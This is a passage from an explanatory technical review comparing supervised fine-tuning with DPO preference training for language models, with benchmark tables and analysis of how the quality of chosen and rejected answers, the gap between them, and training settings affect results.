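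A toy model in the same paper shows how this could happen. There are 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers tend to rank around the 80th percentile in quality, and the student's around the 40th. SFT trains the student on 500,000 of the teacher's answers, while preference training uses 500,000 accurately labelled pairs of the student's own answers. Preference training improves the student less than SFT does, because the student's samples include hardly any very good answers. If the student sometimes wrote better answers than the teacher's, preference training could work better than SFT.

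This doesn't explain the experiment with GPT-4 in both roles, where every pair contained a GPT-4 answer and DPO still added little. The base models may have limited the gain there. Sharma and colleagues found support for this when they swapped the preference data of two models. Llama 7B scored 45.0 on pairs built with its own answers and 47.6 on pairs built with Mistral 7B's. Mistral 7B scored 71.1 on its own pairs and 68.5 on Llama's. Changing the pairs moved each model's score by 2.6 points, with standard errors of about 1.7 points on the scores, while changing the base model moved the score by 23.5 points.

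### How far the 2024 result goes

The headline comparison changed both the loss and the answers. The SFT model was trained on GPT-4's answers, while the DPO model was trained on answers from GPT-3.5 and from itself, with GPT-4 only labelling each pair. The result therefore shows that GPT-4's answers are at least as useful as its labels to a developer with access to it, but not how the two losses compare on the same data. The runs in which GPT-4 both wrote answers and labelled the pairs are much closer to a same-data comparison, since GPT-4 presumably labelled its own answer as better in most pairs.

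The critic was also the evaluator and used the same prompt template for both jobs. Sharma and colleagues point out that this should help DPO, which trains on the preferences that the test measures, so they were surprised that SFT did so well. But a judge may also give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, and SFT on GPT-4's answers teaches a model to write like GPT-4. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The tuning slightly favoured SFT, because they tried three learning rates for it but fixed the learning rate and β for DPO.

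They also warn against applying the finding to human feedback, where earlier studies found gains over SFT. People who write answers at scale may lack the incentive or knowledge to give a detailed, well-informed answer to every prompt, but they may still recognise a better answer when they see one. For a language model, writing a good answer is not especially difficult, and comparing two long answers can take more computation than writing one.

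### SFT on the best of five answers

Pan and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They compared two ways of using the best of the five ranked answers to each prompt. Continued SFT trained on that answer directly, while online DPO used it as the chosen answer and paired it with a new rejected answer that the model generated during training. Their theorem that DPO nearly reduces to SFT, explained in the previous section, applies to this setting.

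Developers more often use offline DPO, where the rejected answers stay fixed. The same paper includes such a run, with the best of the five as the chosen answer and the worst as the rejected one. It has the same starting model and chosen answers, so we can ask how much of its gain SFT reproduces:

share = (SFT score − starting score) / (offline DPO score − starting score)

On AlpacaEval 2, for example, this is (35.8 − 12.7) / (36.5 − 12.7), or 97 per cent. The scores below are averages over three runs and come from training on 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback.

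| Test | Start | SFT | Online DPO | Offline DPO | Share reproduced by SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 12.7 | 35.8 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 97% |
| GSM8K | 76.8 | 79.5 | 79.7 | 80.4 | 75% |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 57.1 | 58.0 | 62.2 | 67% |
| IFEval | 74.3 | 74.1 | 74.5 | 77.4 | none |
| MMLU | 62.1 | 61.6 | 62.0 | 64.8 | none |

In general conversation, SFT on good answers produced nearly all of DPO's gain. It nearly tripled the win rate of a model that had already been through a large round of SFT, and using the rejected answers as well added at most a point or two. On TruthfulQA, SFT reproduced about two thirds of DPO's gain. On IFEval and MMLU, it reproduced none of the gain, and scores fell slightly below the starting model's.

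Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, which gives a score near 80 a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the 0.9-point difference between SFT and offline DPO is weak evidence that either method is better. IFEval has 541 prompts and a standard error of about 1.9 points, so its 3.3-point difference is suggestive but not conclusive. MMLU has around 14,000 questions, so chance in which questions were included is unlikely to explain its 3.2-point difference.

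Results on the other dataset, 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, are less tidy:

- On AlpacaEval 2, SFT raised the score to 18.7 and offline DPO to 20.9, a share of 73 per cent.
- On GSM8K, SFT scored 78.7, slightly above offline DPO's 78.4.
- On TruthfulQA, SFT barely moved the score, to 46.9, against 48.4 for offline DPO.
- On MMLU, SFT lowered the score to 60.4, while offline DPO raised it to 62.8.
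- On IFEval, both methods did harm, with 71.5 after SFT and 72.3 after offline DPO.

The 97 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 is therefore the most favourable large result for SFT, and it falls by a quarter with a different dataset. The share of DPO's gain that SFT reproduces also depends on which DPO run we compare it with. Pan and colleagues trained another DPO model on UltraFeedback, using the second-best answer as the rejected one. Compared with that run, SFT gains more on AlpacaEval 2 and GSM8K and reproduces 87 per cent of the gain on TruthfulQA, but still none of it on IFEval or MMLU.

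The SFT run may not have used the best learning rate. Pan and colleagues used only 10⁻⁶ and report no search over other rates. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained their SFT model at six times that rate, although from a different starting point. A different rate might have raised the SFT scores, or it might have erased more of the model's existing knowledge and lowered its MMLU score further.

### Does DPO reduce to SFT?

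For online DPO, the experiment agrees well with the theorem. Across both datasets and all five tests, the largest difference between online DPO and SFT is 1.8 points, on AlpacaEval 2, and most are below half a point. Both runs used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. This largely cancels the theorem's constant factor of β/2, which could otherwise make DPO learn far more slowly than SFT.

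Matching scores are limited evidence that two models learned similar things, since different training can produce equal scores. Still, the scores match on the tests where the model got worse as well as on those where it improved, which would be surprising if it had learned quite different things from the two methods.

Offline DPO differs from online DPO only in its rejected answers; the loss, β and chosen answers are the same. On UltraFeedback, offline DPO scored higher than online DPO by 4.2 points on TruthfulQA, 2.9 on IFEval and 2.8 on MMLU. Going from SFT to online DPO, which changes the loss, added less than a point on each of these tests. So most of offline DPO's advantage over SFT comes from its fixed, poor rejected answers.

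This fits the mathematics, because the effect of the rejected answers nearly cancels only when the current model writes them. It fits less well with Pan and colleagues' conclusion that the quality of the rejected answers matters little. They base this conclusion on runs comparing different fixed sets of rejected answers, which a later section examines.

"DPO reduces to SFT" is thus a fair description of online DPO with fixed chosen answers. Applied to DPO in general, the claim holds for little beyond the AlpacaEval 2 result on UltraFeedback.

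Even where SFT matches DPO, the preference labels may have contributed. A reward model picked the best of five answers for SFT to train on, so the SFT data contains some of the information from the comparison, even though the SFT loss doesn't use the rejected answers.

### SFT needs good enough answers

A less careful choice of answers can make SFT much worse. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) compares DPO with SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen answers. On AlpacaEval, Mistral-7B had win rates below 2 per cent after SFT, with or without length control, and above 9 per cent after DPO. Llama-3-8B's rates were below 3 per cent after SFT and around 5 per cent after DPO. The paper's explanation is that UltraFeedback was built for preference learning, so its chosen answers need only be better than the alternatives.

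Pan and colleagues used many of the same prompts but added answers from other models and used a strong reward model to pick the best. This may explain much of the difference. But the starting models and training settings also differed, and win rates below 2 per cent suggest that SFT damaged the model in some more basic way.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports that the relative performance of SFT and DPO depends on model size. Li trained four sizes of Qwen 2.5 Instruct on the GSM8K training problems and tested them on the GSM8K test set.

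| Parameters | Start | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| 1.5 | 31.2 | 54.4 | 49.1 |
| 3 | 10.7 | 18.4 | 14.4 |
| 7 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 83.9 |

SFT and DPO used different data in this comparison. SFT used the reference solutions from GSM8K, while the DPO pairs came from the model's own attempts. We would expect this pattern if SFT depends on answers that are better than the model's own. A small model can learn a lot from the reference solutions, but a model that already solves three quarters of the problems may gain little from them.

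Formatting complicates this reading. The scores at three billion parameters are odd because the test accepts only one answer format. When Li accepted any format, the untrained model scored 62.9. At seven billion, the SFT model scored 3.9 points lower with strict scoring than with lenient scoring, while the model trained with SimPO, another preference loss, scored 4.9 points higher. SimPO's lead over SFT is therefore 9.4 points with strict scoring but only about 0.6 with lenient scoring. Much of SFT's apparent failure at this size may come from not writing answers in the expected format.

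Li also found that the two methods scored almost the same on three tests of general reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter models averaged 59.1 after SFT and 59.2 after DPO. But the untrained model scored 59.3, so neither method had improved general reasoning.

### Ties with a simple explanation

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) compared the SFT and DPO losses on the same examples. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to say whether two questions mean the same thing. For DPO, the correct label was the chosen answer and the wrong label was the rejected one. SFT reached 89.9 per cent accuracy, DPO without prior SFT reached 89.5, and SFT followed by DPO reached 90.1. Each figure comes from a single run.

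This tie was predictable from the formulas. With only two possible labels, the chosen label c determines the rejected label r, so the pair contains no extra information. The losses are also nearly the same. Let s = log π(c | x) − log π(r | x). Since the two probabilities add up to one, π(c | x) = σ(s), and the SFT loss is −log σ(s). Feng and Yang's DPO loss has no reference model, so it is −log σ(β × s). At β = 1 the two losses are identical, and at Feng and Yang's β of 0.2 they differ only by a scaling factor inside the logistic function. The result is only weak evidence about open-ended writing, where an answer can be wrong in many ways and a rejected answer can show the model one of them.

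SFT outperformed DPO in one comparison on instruction following. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) expands each IFEval prompt into ten variants and counts a success only when a model gets all ten right. For training, the researchers generated about 6,600 similar prompts, sampled answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and used a program to find the answers that met every requirement. SFT on those answers raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score to more than 45 per cent, while DPO on the same prompts did worse.

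The rejected answers were probably a poor choice, because they came from the same strong model and many had met some of the requirements. When none of the sampled answers failed, the researchers rejected the longest one, even though it was correct. Both methods used the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is a hundred times the rate Pan and colleagues chose for DPO. However, this run trained only a small set of added parameters, which usually calls for a higher rate. The researchers draw no conclusion about which method is better.

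SFT improved instruction following in this experiment, whereas continued SFT had not improved IFEval scores in the Tülu experiment. In the Tülu experiment, a reward model had picked the training answers for general quality. In this one, a program had checked that the answers followed the instructions, and the training prompts closely resembled the test. So SFT can improve instruction following when the answers are selected for it, at least on prompts similar to those used in training.

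### Adding DPO after SFT

If SFT followed by DPO scores the same as SFT alone, the preference stage added nothing. This is a different result from the two losses performing equally well on the same dataset.

Human assessors in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compared models trained with SFT alone to models trained with SFT plus DPO. On one team's own 50 prompts, the team's SFT model won 10 per cent of comparisons and its SFT plus DPO model won 12 per cent, with ties or joint failures in the rest. Both had beaten the untrained model by 64 per cent to 2, so SFT accounted for essentially all of the improvement. DPO seemed to help a second team's model. On 100 prompts from outside that team's own set, assessors preferred the model with DPO in 40 cases and the one without it in 22.

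In formal reasoning, where a program checks the answers, adding DPO after SFT led to few new solutions. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) reports that the SFT and DPO versions of a four-billion-parameter model solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO version alone solved another 25, and the SFT version alone solved another 8. DPO helped more with reliability, raising the rate of verified correct answers by 4.6 percentage points in a 27-billion-parameter model.

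*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) found that offline DPO without an earlier SFT stage often failed to beat SFT alone, especially with larger models such as Llama-3.1-8B. In comparisons that start from a base model, SFT may therefore outperform DPO simply because the model has not yet learned to answer questions.

*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), discussed in the section on hallucination, found that SFT also matched a preference loss on the same pairs in code completion. The clearest case against SFT is Olmo 3, for which Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on the chosen answers lowered the model's score on every test, while DPO on the full pairs produced strong gains.

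## When does DPO succeed where supervised training fails?

DPO's clearest advantage over SFT comes when the chosen answers are no better than what the model already writes. SFT on such answers does not improve the model and can make it worse, while DPO can still learn from how they differ from the rejected answers. DPO can also help when the chosen answers are good but the model has already learned most of what they contain. However, many of the gains are small, and some later experiments with similar data found none.

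### Early comparisons

Rafailov and colleagues (2023) found that models trained with DPO beat models trained with SFT on the chosen answers in both summarisation and dialogue, although in dialogue the DPO model had extra training. Later that year, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues ran a similar comparison in *Zephyr*, while building a chat model from Mistral 7B. They started with SFT on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5, then turned to UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had scored four answers to each prompt. One copy of the model had an epoch (a full pass through the data) of further SFT on the top-scoring answers. Another had an epoch of DPO, with the top-scoring answer as chosen and one of the other three, picked at random, as rejected.

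On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, the starting model scored 6.64. Further SFT lowered this to 6.19 and DPO raised it to 7.00. On the original AlpacaEval, the win rate was 85.7 per cent at the start, 78.5 after further SFT and 86.1 after DPO. These win rates have standard errors of 1.2 to 1.4 points, so DPO's gain on AlpacaEval could be chance. Nearly all of the gap between DPO and SFT on AlpacaEval comes from SFT lowering the win rate. The SFT learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵, forty times the DPO rate, which may have made SFT's results worse.

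DPO also depended on the first round of SFT. When Tunstall and colleagues applied DPO directly to the base model, the resulting model scored 4.76 on MT-Bench and 30.8 per cent on AlpacaEval, and struggled to follow the chat format.

Gorbatovski and colleagues found a larger difference in a test that used only UltraFeedback. One epoch of SFT on the chosen answers gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B a length-controlled win rate of 6.7% on AlpacaEval 2, and a further epoch of preference training on the same dataset raised it to 23.4%. The rise can't have come from new prompts or chosen answers, because the second epoch added none. Longer training might have helped by itself, but another epoch of SFT would have had to more than triple the win rate to match preference training, which seems unlikely given that further SFT made Zephyr worse.

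Both tests use UltraFeedback, where a chosen answer only has to be better than the alternatives. SFT might have failed because many of the chosen answers were poor.

### Learning from answers no better than the model's own

Geng and colleagues made the chosen answers poor on purpose. They removed every UltraFeedback answer written by a model rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between anonymous answers. This excluded GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and left Vicuna-33B, rated 1091, as the best source. They then trained two higher-rated models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (1103) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (1176), with either SFT on the chosen answers or DPO on the pairs.

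In a second experiment, the chosen answers were the model's own, so they were no better than what it already produced. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a three-billion-parameter model from the same family each answered 50,000 prompts, always picking the most probable next token. DPO then trained the larger model to prefer its own answers to the smaller model's. For comparison, Geng and colleagues also ran SFT on the larger model's answers, and DPO with the labels reversed. The table gives the larger model's results in both experiments, with the average taken over eight tests.

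| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | MATH | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 24.9 | 78.2 | 43.0 | 55.1 |
| SFT on weaker models' chosen answers | 56.1 | 8.9 | 59.9 | 34.6 | 49.1 |
| DPO on weaker models' pairs | 64.5 | 26.3 | 81.1 | 43.9 | 56.2 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 | 24.3 | 76.3 | 42.2 | 53.4 |
| DPO, own answers over the smaller model's | 64.3 | 25.7 | 80.0 | 43.5 | 55.6 |
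| DPO, smaller model's answers over its own | 63.2 | 22.9 | 78.6 | 42.3 | 54.6 |

With the weaker models' data, SFT lowered the average by 7.8 points and DPO raised it by 0.6. The smaller Llama started at 57.8 and scored 54.0 after SFT and 59.0 after DPO. So most of the gap between the two methods again comes from the drop under SFT, which DPO avoided.

The size of that harm depends partly on the training settings. Geng and colleagues tried SFT for one or two epochs at three learning rates, the lowest of which was 10⁻⁶. A lower rate would have changed the model less and probably done less harm. But few developers would choose to imitate answers this weak, so the size of the harm matters less than the fact that DPO improved the model at all.

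The experiment with the model's own answers is easier to interpret. The chosen answers come from roughly the same distribution as the starting model's answers (π_w ≈ π₀ in the earlier minimiser formula), so a perfect fit by SFT would change little. DPO instead exaggerates the differences between the larger model's answers and the smaller one's, which should mostly be an improvement if the larger model is better. In practice, SFT lowered the average by 1.2 points, and Geng and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to its own answers.

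With the labels reversed, DPO made the model slightly worse, so the loss can't have caused the gain alone.

Gains of 0.4 and 0.6 points are not convincing on their own. Given the number of questions in the eight tests, each average has a standard error of up to about half a point, though the difference between models is less uncertain because they answered the same questions. About half of the 0.4-point gain comes from IFEval. The consistency across runs is stronger evidence, since DPO scored above the starting model and SFT scored below it in all three comparisons.

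The bold-heading experiment from the first section shows the same effect in an extreme form. DPO on pairs where the preferred response had three headings and the rejected one had two raised the average number of headings from 5.9 to 81.1. When Geng and colleagues reversed the pairs, the average dropped to 1.1.

A count of 81.1 isn't an improvement in any ordinary sense. In one example, the trained model put nearly every word in bold. SFT can also overshoot its training data, since training on answers with nine headings raised the average to 24.6. But SFT raised the count when the training answers had more headings than the model normally wrote and lowered it when they had fewer, whereas DPO raised it even though both answers in each pair had fewer.

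### Matching Tülu 3 without a strong model

Gains were larger in a more realistic test. Tülu 3's preference data contains 271,000 prompts, with answers from strong models, including some with 70 billion parameters or more. GPT-4o scored the answers, at a cost of about 10,000 dollars. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced the answer pairs. Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct wrote every chosen answer and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct wrote every rejected one, so no judge chose between them. GPT-4o gave the new chosen answers an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the originals.

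One pair shows what the model could learn from such data. In the prompt, a pupil brings 30 cupcakes to a class of 27, of whom three are ill, and gives one to everyone present, including the teacher and an assistant. The larger Qwen model subtracts 26 and correctly gets four left over, while the smaller one leaves out the two adults and gets six. In other pairs, the chosen answer has more detail or includes reasoning where the rejected answer gives only a conclusion.

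DPO on the weak pairs raised the average score over 11 tests from 57.2 to 63.4. The official Tülu 3 model, trained on the original pairs, scored 63.0. Both teams picked the best of several random seeds, so the 0.4-point difference is best read as a tie.

| Test | Starting model | Qwen 2.5 3B (writes chosen answers) | After DPO on weak pairs | After DPO on Tülu 3 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
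| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.2 | 17.8 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 77.7 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| IFEval | 71.3 | 64.0 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| MATH | 31.2 | 63.1 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| MMLU | 66.1 | 69.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 57.2 | 57.7 | 56.1 |

The chosen answers were weak only on average. The Qwen model scores twice as high as the starting model on MATH and about ten points higher on TruthfulQA, so some of the gains on those tests may come from learning the Qwen model's answers directly. That can't easily explain the gain on IFEval, where the Qwen model scores about seven points lower than the starting model, yet training still raised the starting model's score by more than seven points. On AlpacaEval 2, the trained model scored twice as high as the Qwen model.

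Two other datasets address this problem. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scores 75.7 on GSM8K, slightly below the starting model's 76.0, yet training on pairs of its answers and those of a one-billion-parameter Llama raised the starting model's score to 81.5. Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct averages 45.8, yet training on pairs with its answers as the chosen responses raised the starting model's average to 59.3. The logistic-regression theorem described earlier gives one reason why the difference between two weak sources can help a stronger model.

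The result also held for another starting model. With prompts from the OLMo 2 preference dataset, Qwen pairs raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT's average from 50.0 to 55.0, and the original judged pairs raised it to 54.8. The rule for choosing an answer also didn't seem to matter much. GPT-4o's labels matched the larger-model rule on 80.5 per cent of the pairs, and training Tülu-3-8B-SFT with those labels instead gave an average of 62.9.

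Safety got worse, however. Geng and colleagues measured resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The average over three tests fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after DPO on the Qwen pairs, and to 79.1 with the Tülu 3 data. They suggest that the contrast between the Qwen models worked against safety, because the larger model is easier to jailbreak than the smaller one (57.6 against 71.1). But the larger Llama resists jailbreaks better than the smaller one, and DPO on the Llama pairs still lowered resistance to 82.0. The contrast may therefore explain some of the loss, but not all of it. The prompts that these datasets share are another possible cause.

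### Reasoning traces in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is a harder test for DPO because its chosen answers are strong. For the version that reasons step by step, Ettinger and colleagues used Geng and colleagues' method to build pairs of reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen traces and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, as in the chat version's data. Further SFT on the chosen traces lowered the model's scores, while DPO on the pairs raised them, as the previous section reported.

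Weak answers can't be the reason SFT failed here, but the model's earlier training might be. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), Liu, Ranjan and colleagues put the SFT dataset for the seven-billion-parameter version at about 2.27 million examples. After that many examples of careful reasoning, more imitation may add little. But the poor traces from Qwen3-0.6B give the model examples of reasoning to avoid, which SFT never did. Ettinger and colleagues describe the result as extending the model's reasoning beyond what SFT alone can provide.

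This is strong evidence that the contrast can be useful after imitation has stopped helping, but the benefit in the finished model looks modest. When Liu and colleagues tested the released seven-billion-parameter versions, the average over 12 tests was 69.3 after SFT and 69.8 after DPO. Scores rose on nine tests, including by 3.4 points on AGIEval, a set of exam questions, but fell by 4.6 points on IFEval.

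Liu and colleagues also had trouble applying the recipe to their own model, AMD's Instella-MoE. At first, DPO on the Olmo pairs left it less accurate than the SFT model. The same recipe had not done this to a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which much of the network consists of blocks called experts. A router sends each token to six of the 64 experts in a layer, so the model uses only 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token.

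The cause was the router. Two mechanisms adjust the routing to spread tokens evenly across the experts, and the developers had set them up for much higher learning rates than the 8 × 10⁻⁸ they used for DPO. DPO changed the top-ranked expert for 54 per cent of tokens with these mechanisms on, but for only 5 per cent with them off. With them off, the average score rose from 71.6 after SFT to 72.7 after DPO.

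So neither the DPO formula nor the pairs were at fault in the first run, and it would have been wrong to blame either based on that run alone. The second run has no SFT arm to compare against, and AlpacaEval 2 accounts for nearly half of its average gain. Its IFEval score fell by 4.4 points, about as much as for Olmo 3, which suggests that this set of pairs makes models worse at following precise instructions, whatever its effect on their reasoning.

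### When the contrast is mostly style

A model trained with a preference loss can learn any consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers, including differences unrelated to quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that this makes it risky to use pairs from only two models. They started with the preference data for OLMo2-1B-SFT, in which the answers come from many models and a judge labels them. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with pairs from a larger and a smaller model of the same family, always marking the larger model's answer as chosen.

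DPO on the original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score over four tests by 4.8 points. When five different pairs of models generated the data, the changes ranged from −0.9 to +0.7 points, with a mean of −0.1. Curci and colleagues then trained six other models and evaluated them on seven tests. The table gives the change in each model's average score, in percentage points.

| Trained model | Many generators and a judge | Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B |
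|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | +4.8 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.2 | +0.2 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +3.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | +1.1 | −3.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| Aya-23-8B | +1.8 | +0.8 |

The pairs from two Qwen models did worse than the original data every time, and they harmed three of the seven models.

Curci and colleagues explain this with features that reveal which model wrote an answer. Suppose the larger model uses bold text in a share p_c of its answers and the smaller one in a share p_r. Someone who has to guess which answer is chosen could pick the one with bold text, and toss a coin if both or neither have it. If the models write independently and the larger one uses bold text more often, this guess is right with probability

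½ + ½ × (p_c − p_r)

Suppose one model writes all the preferred answers and uses bold text in 80 per cent of them, while another writes all the rejected answers and uses it in 30 per cent. A rule that picks the answer with bold text, and guesses when both or neither have it, is right 75 per cent of the time. A model can therefore lower its DPO loss by using more bold text, without writing better answers. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the gap between their habits stays the same. If many models write the answers and a judge chooses between them, each model's answers can appear on either side of a pair, so their habits largely cancel out, unless the better models share a habit that has nothing to do with quality.

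The training records fit this explanation. Models trained on the two-generator pairs learned to order them correctly about 27 per cent more often than models trained on the judged pairs did, but they did worse on the tests. Length was an obvious clue in some datasets. Qwen3-4B's answer, for example, was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82 per cent of pairs. The OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length difference, yet models trained on them still performed poorly. For one OLMo 2 pair of generating models, Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 11 formatting features of answers to GSM8K problems. It separated chosen from rejected answers with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For another pair of generating models, it scored 1.00.

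None of this proves that formatting caused the poor results, because Curci and colleagues did not remove the features and retrain. They did test whether more variety helps, by drawing answers from nine models ranked by their scores on three tests, without using a judge. The gain rose from 0.6 points with the average two-generator dataset to 1.5 for Qwen2-1.5B, and from 0.8 to 2.0 for Gemma2-2B. It rose slightly for Qwen1.5-4B but not for Mistral-7B. The judged data still produced considerably larger gains for all four, so variety accounts for only part of the difference.

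These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who twice matched the results of judged data using pairs from only two models. Model size doesn't seem to fully explain the difference, since Curci and colleagues also had poor results with models of seven and eight billion parameters. The choice of models used to generate the pairs may matter. In the Qwen 2.5 pairs that worked for Tülu, the chosen answers were a little shorter on average than the rejected ones, so the model couldn't lower its loss just by writing longer answers.

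The training settings may also matter. Curci and colleagues found that two-generator pairs often caused severe losses at higher learning rates, and searched rates down to 10⁻⁸ to test these pairs fairly. Geng and colleagues also tuned the number of pairs and chose the best of five seeds for their top result, which probably raised it somewhat. Neither group tried the other's generating models, so we can't tell which of these differences explains the disagreement.

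Curci and colleagues found that a quality gap between two models doesn't guarantee a gain from DPO. They did not run SFT on the chosen answers, so their results don't show that SFT would have been a better choice.

### Does earlier SFT make the comparison unfair?

Most of the models in these comparisons had already been through extensive SFT. If a model has already learned nearly everything it can from imitation, more SFT will seem to add little compared with DPO, even if SFT would have worked well earlier in training. Geng and colleagues raise this possibility for Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which improved more from DPO with chosen answers from the three-billion-parameter Qwen model than from SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter one.

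The concern is reasonable, but this model could still learn from imitation. In the same experiment, SFT improved it whenever the answers came from a Qwen model with a higher average score, and stronger Qwen models produced larger gains. In the test by Pan and colleagues described earlier, SFT on the best of five answers raised its AlpacaEval 2 score by 23 points but did not improve its IFEval or MMLU scores. Earlier SFT therefore seems to limit the gains from further SFT much more on some tests than on others.

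SFT also failed when the model had much more left to learn. Zephyr had been trained on only about 200,000 dialogues when further SFT made it worse, and the SFT model in the UltraFeedback-only test started from a base model. In both cases, poor training answers or unsuitable settings are a more likely explanation than too much earlier SFT.

In the experiments with weak answers, earlier training mattered because it had already taken Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct past the level of Vicuna-33B. A base model that had never learned to answer questions would probably benefit from imitating Vicuna-33B. SFT failed because the answers were worse than the model's own, and it would have failed for any model that already gave better answers than the data. Earlier SFT is most likely to have affected the comparison for Olmo 3, because the chosen traces were strong and the model had already seen so many like them.

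Researchers could measure the effect directly by running both methods from checkpoints with different amounts of earlier SFT. Gorbatovski and colleagues have already built suitable checkpoints by training Llama 3.1 8B on between 1 and 100 per cent of UltraChat's roughly 208,000 dialogues. They found that with 5 to 10 per cent of the dialogues, most preference losses reached at least 95 per cent of the score they achieved with the full set. DPO therefore doesn't seem to need a starting model with extensive SFT. Running SFT on the chosen answers, starting from each checkpoint, would show whether DPO's advantage over SFT depends on having such a model.

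## Which property of the preference data matters most?

Improving the quality of the chosen answers gives the largest gains in general conversation, but no single property of the data predicts how well DPO will work. Widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers also helps up to a point, and on some tests it matters about as much. The source of the answers can matter more than either. In one controlled experiment, DPO with chosen answers from a much stronger model made the starting model worse, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same answers improved it.

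### Changing one side of the pair

Pan and colleagues drew their five ranked answers to each prompt from existing datasets and Mistral models, and labelled them best, high, medium, low and worst. On UltraFeedback, the reward model's average scores for these tiers were −0.93, −3.22, −4.18, −4.90 and −8.54. Zero has no special meaning on this scale, so only the differences matter. Each row below gives results for one DPO setup for Tülu-3-8B-SFT, averaged over three runs. The gap is the difference between the two tiers' average scores.

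| Chosen / rejected | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low / worst | 3.6 | 25.8 | 79.3 | 76.5 | 61.4 | 56.1 |
| Medium / worst | 4.4 | 26.7 | 78.6 | 75.8 | 62.1 | 58.0 |
| High / worst | 5.3 | 30.9 | 79.5 | 77.0 | 63.7 | 61.3 |
| Best / worst | 7.6 | 36.5 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 64.8 | 62.2 |
| Best / low | 4.0 | 34.5 | 80.8 | 76.9 | 63.4 | 58.6 |
| Best / medium | 3.3 | 34.2 | 80.2 | 76.7 | 63.3 | 59.4 |
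| Best / high | 2.3 | 33.6 | 79.0 | 76.0 | 62.5 | 58.7 |

When the worst answers were the rejected ones, improving the chosen answers from low quality to the best raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best answers were the chosen ones, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% as the rejected answers changed, even though the rejected answers' scores covered a wider range than the chosen answers' had.

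The first of these comparisons also doubles the gap. The low/worst and best/low rows of the table help to separate the effects, because they have similar gaps but very different chosen answers. Moving from low/worst to best/low raises the win rate by 8.7 points. Replacing the low rejected answers with the worst ones then widens the gap without changing the chosen answers, and adds another 2.0 points. So about four fifths of the 10.7-point rise comes from better chosen answers.

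The split is different on other tests. On MMLU, improving the chosen answers accounts for 2.0 points and widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers accounts for 1.4. On TruthfulQA, the wider gap contributes more, 3.6 points compared with 2.5. The IFEval score barely changes with either, and the wider gap slightly lowers the GSM8K score.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the rejected answers has no consistent effect. Their Open Assistant 2 results fit this conclusion, since the win rate stayed between 19.2 and 20.9 whichever answers they rejected. On UltraFeedback, however, AlpacaEval 2, IFEval and MMLU scores all rose at every step as the rejected answers got worse. Some of these increases are small enough to be chance, but chance is less likely to explain the whole pattern because all three scores rose in the same order.

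### Changing only the gap

Pan and colleagues also built six datasets from the original UltraFeedback answers to test the gap more directly. The first two rows below have the same chosen answers, and so do the next two.

| Average score of chosen answers | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
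| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

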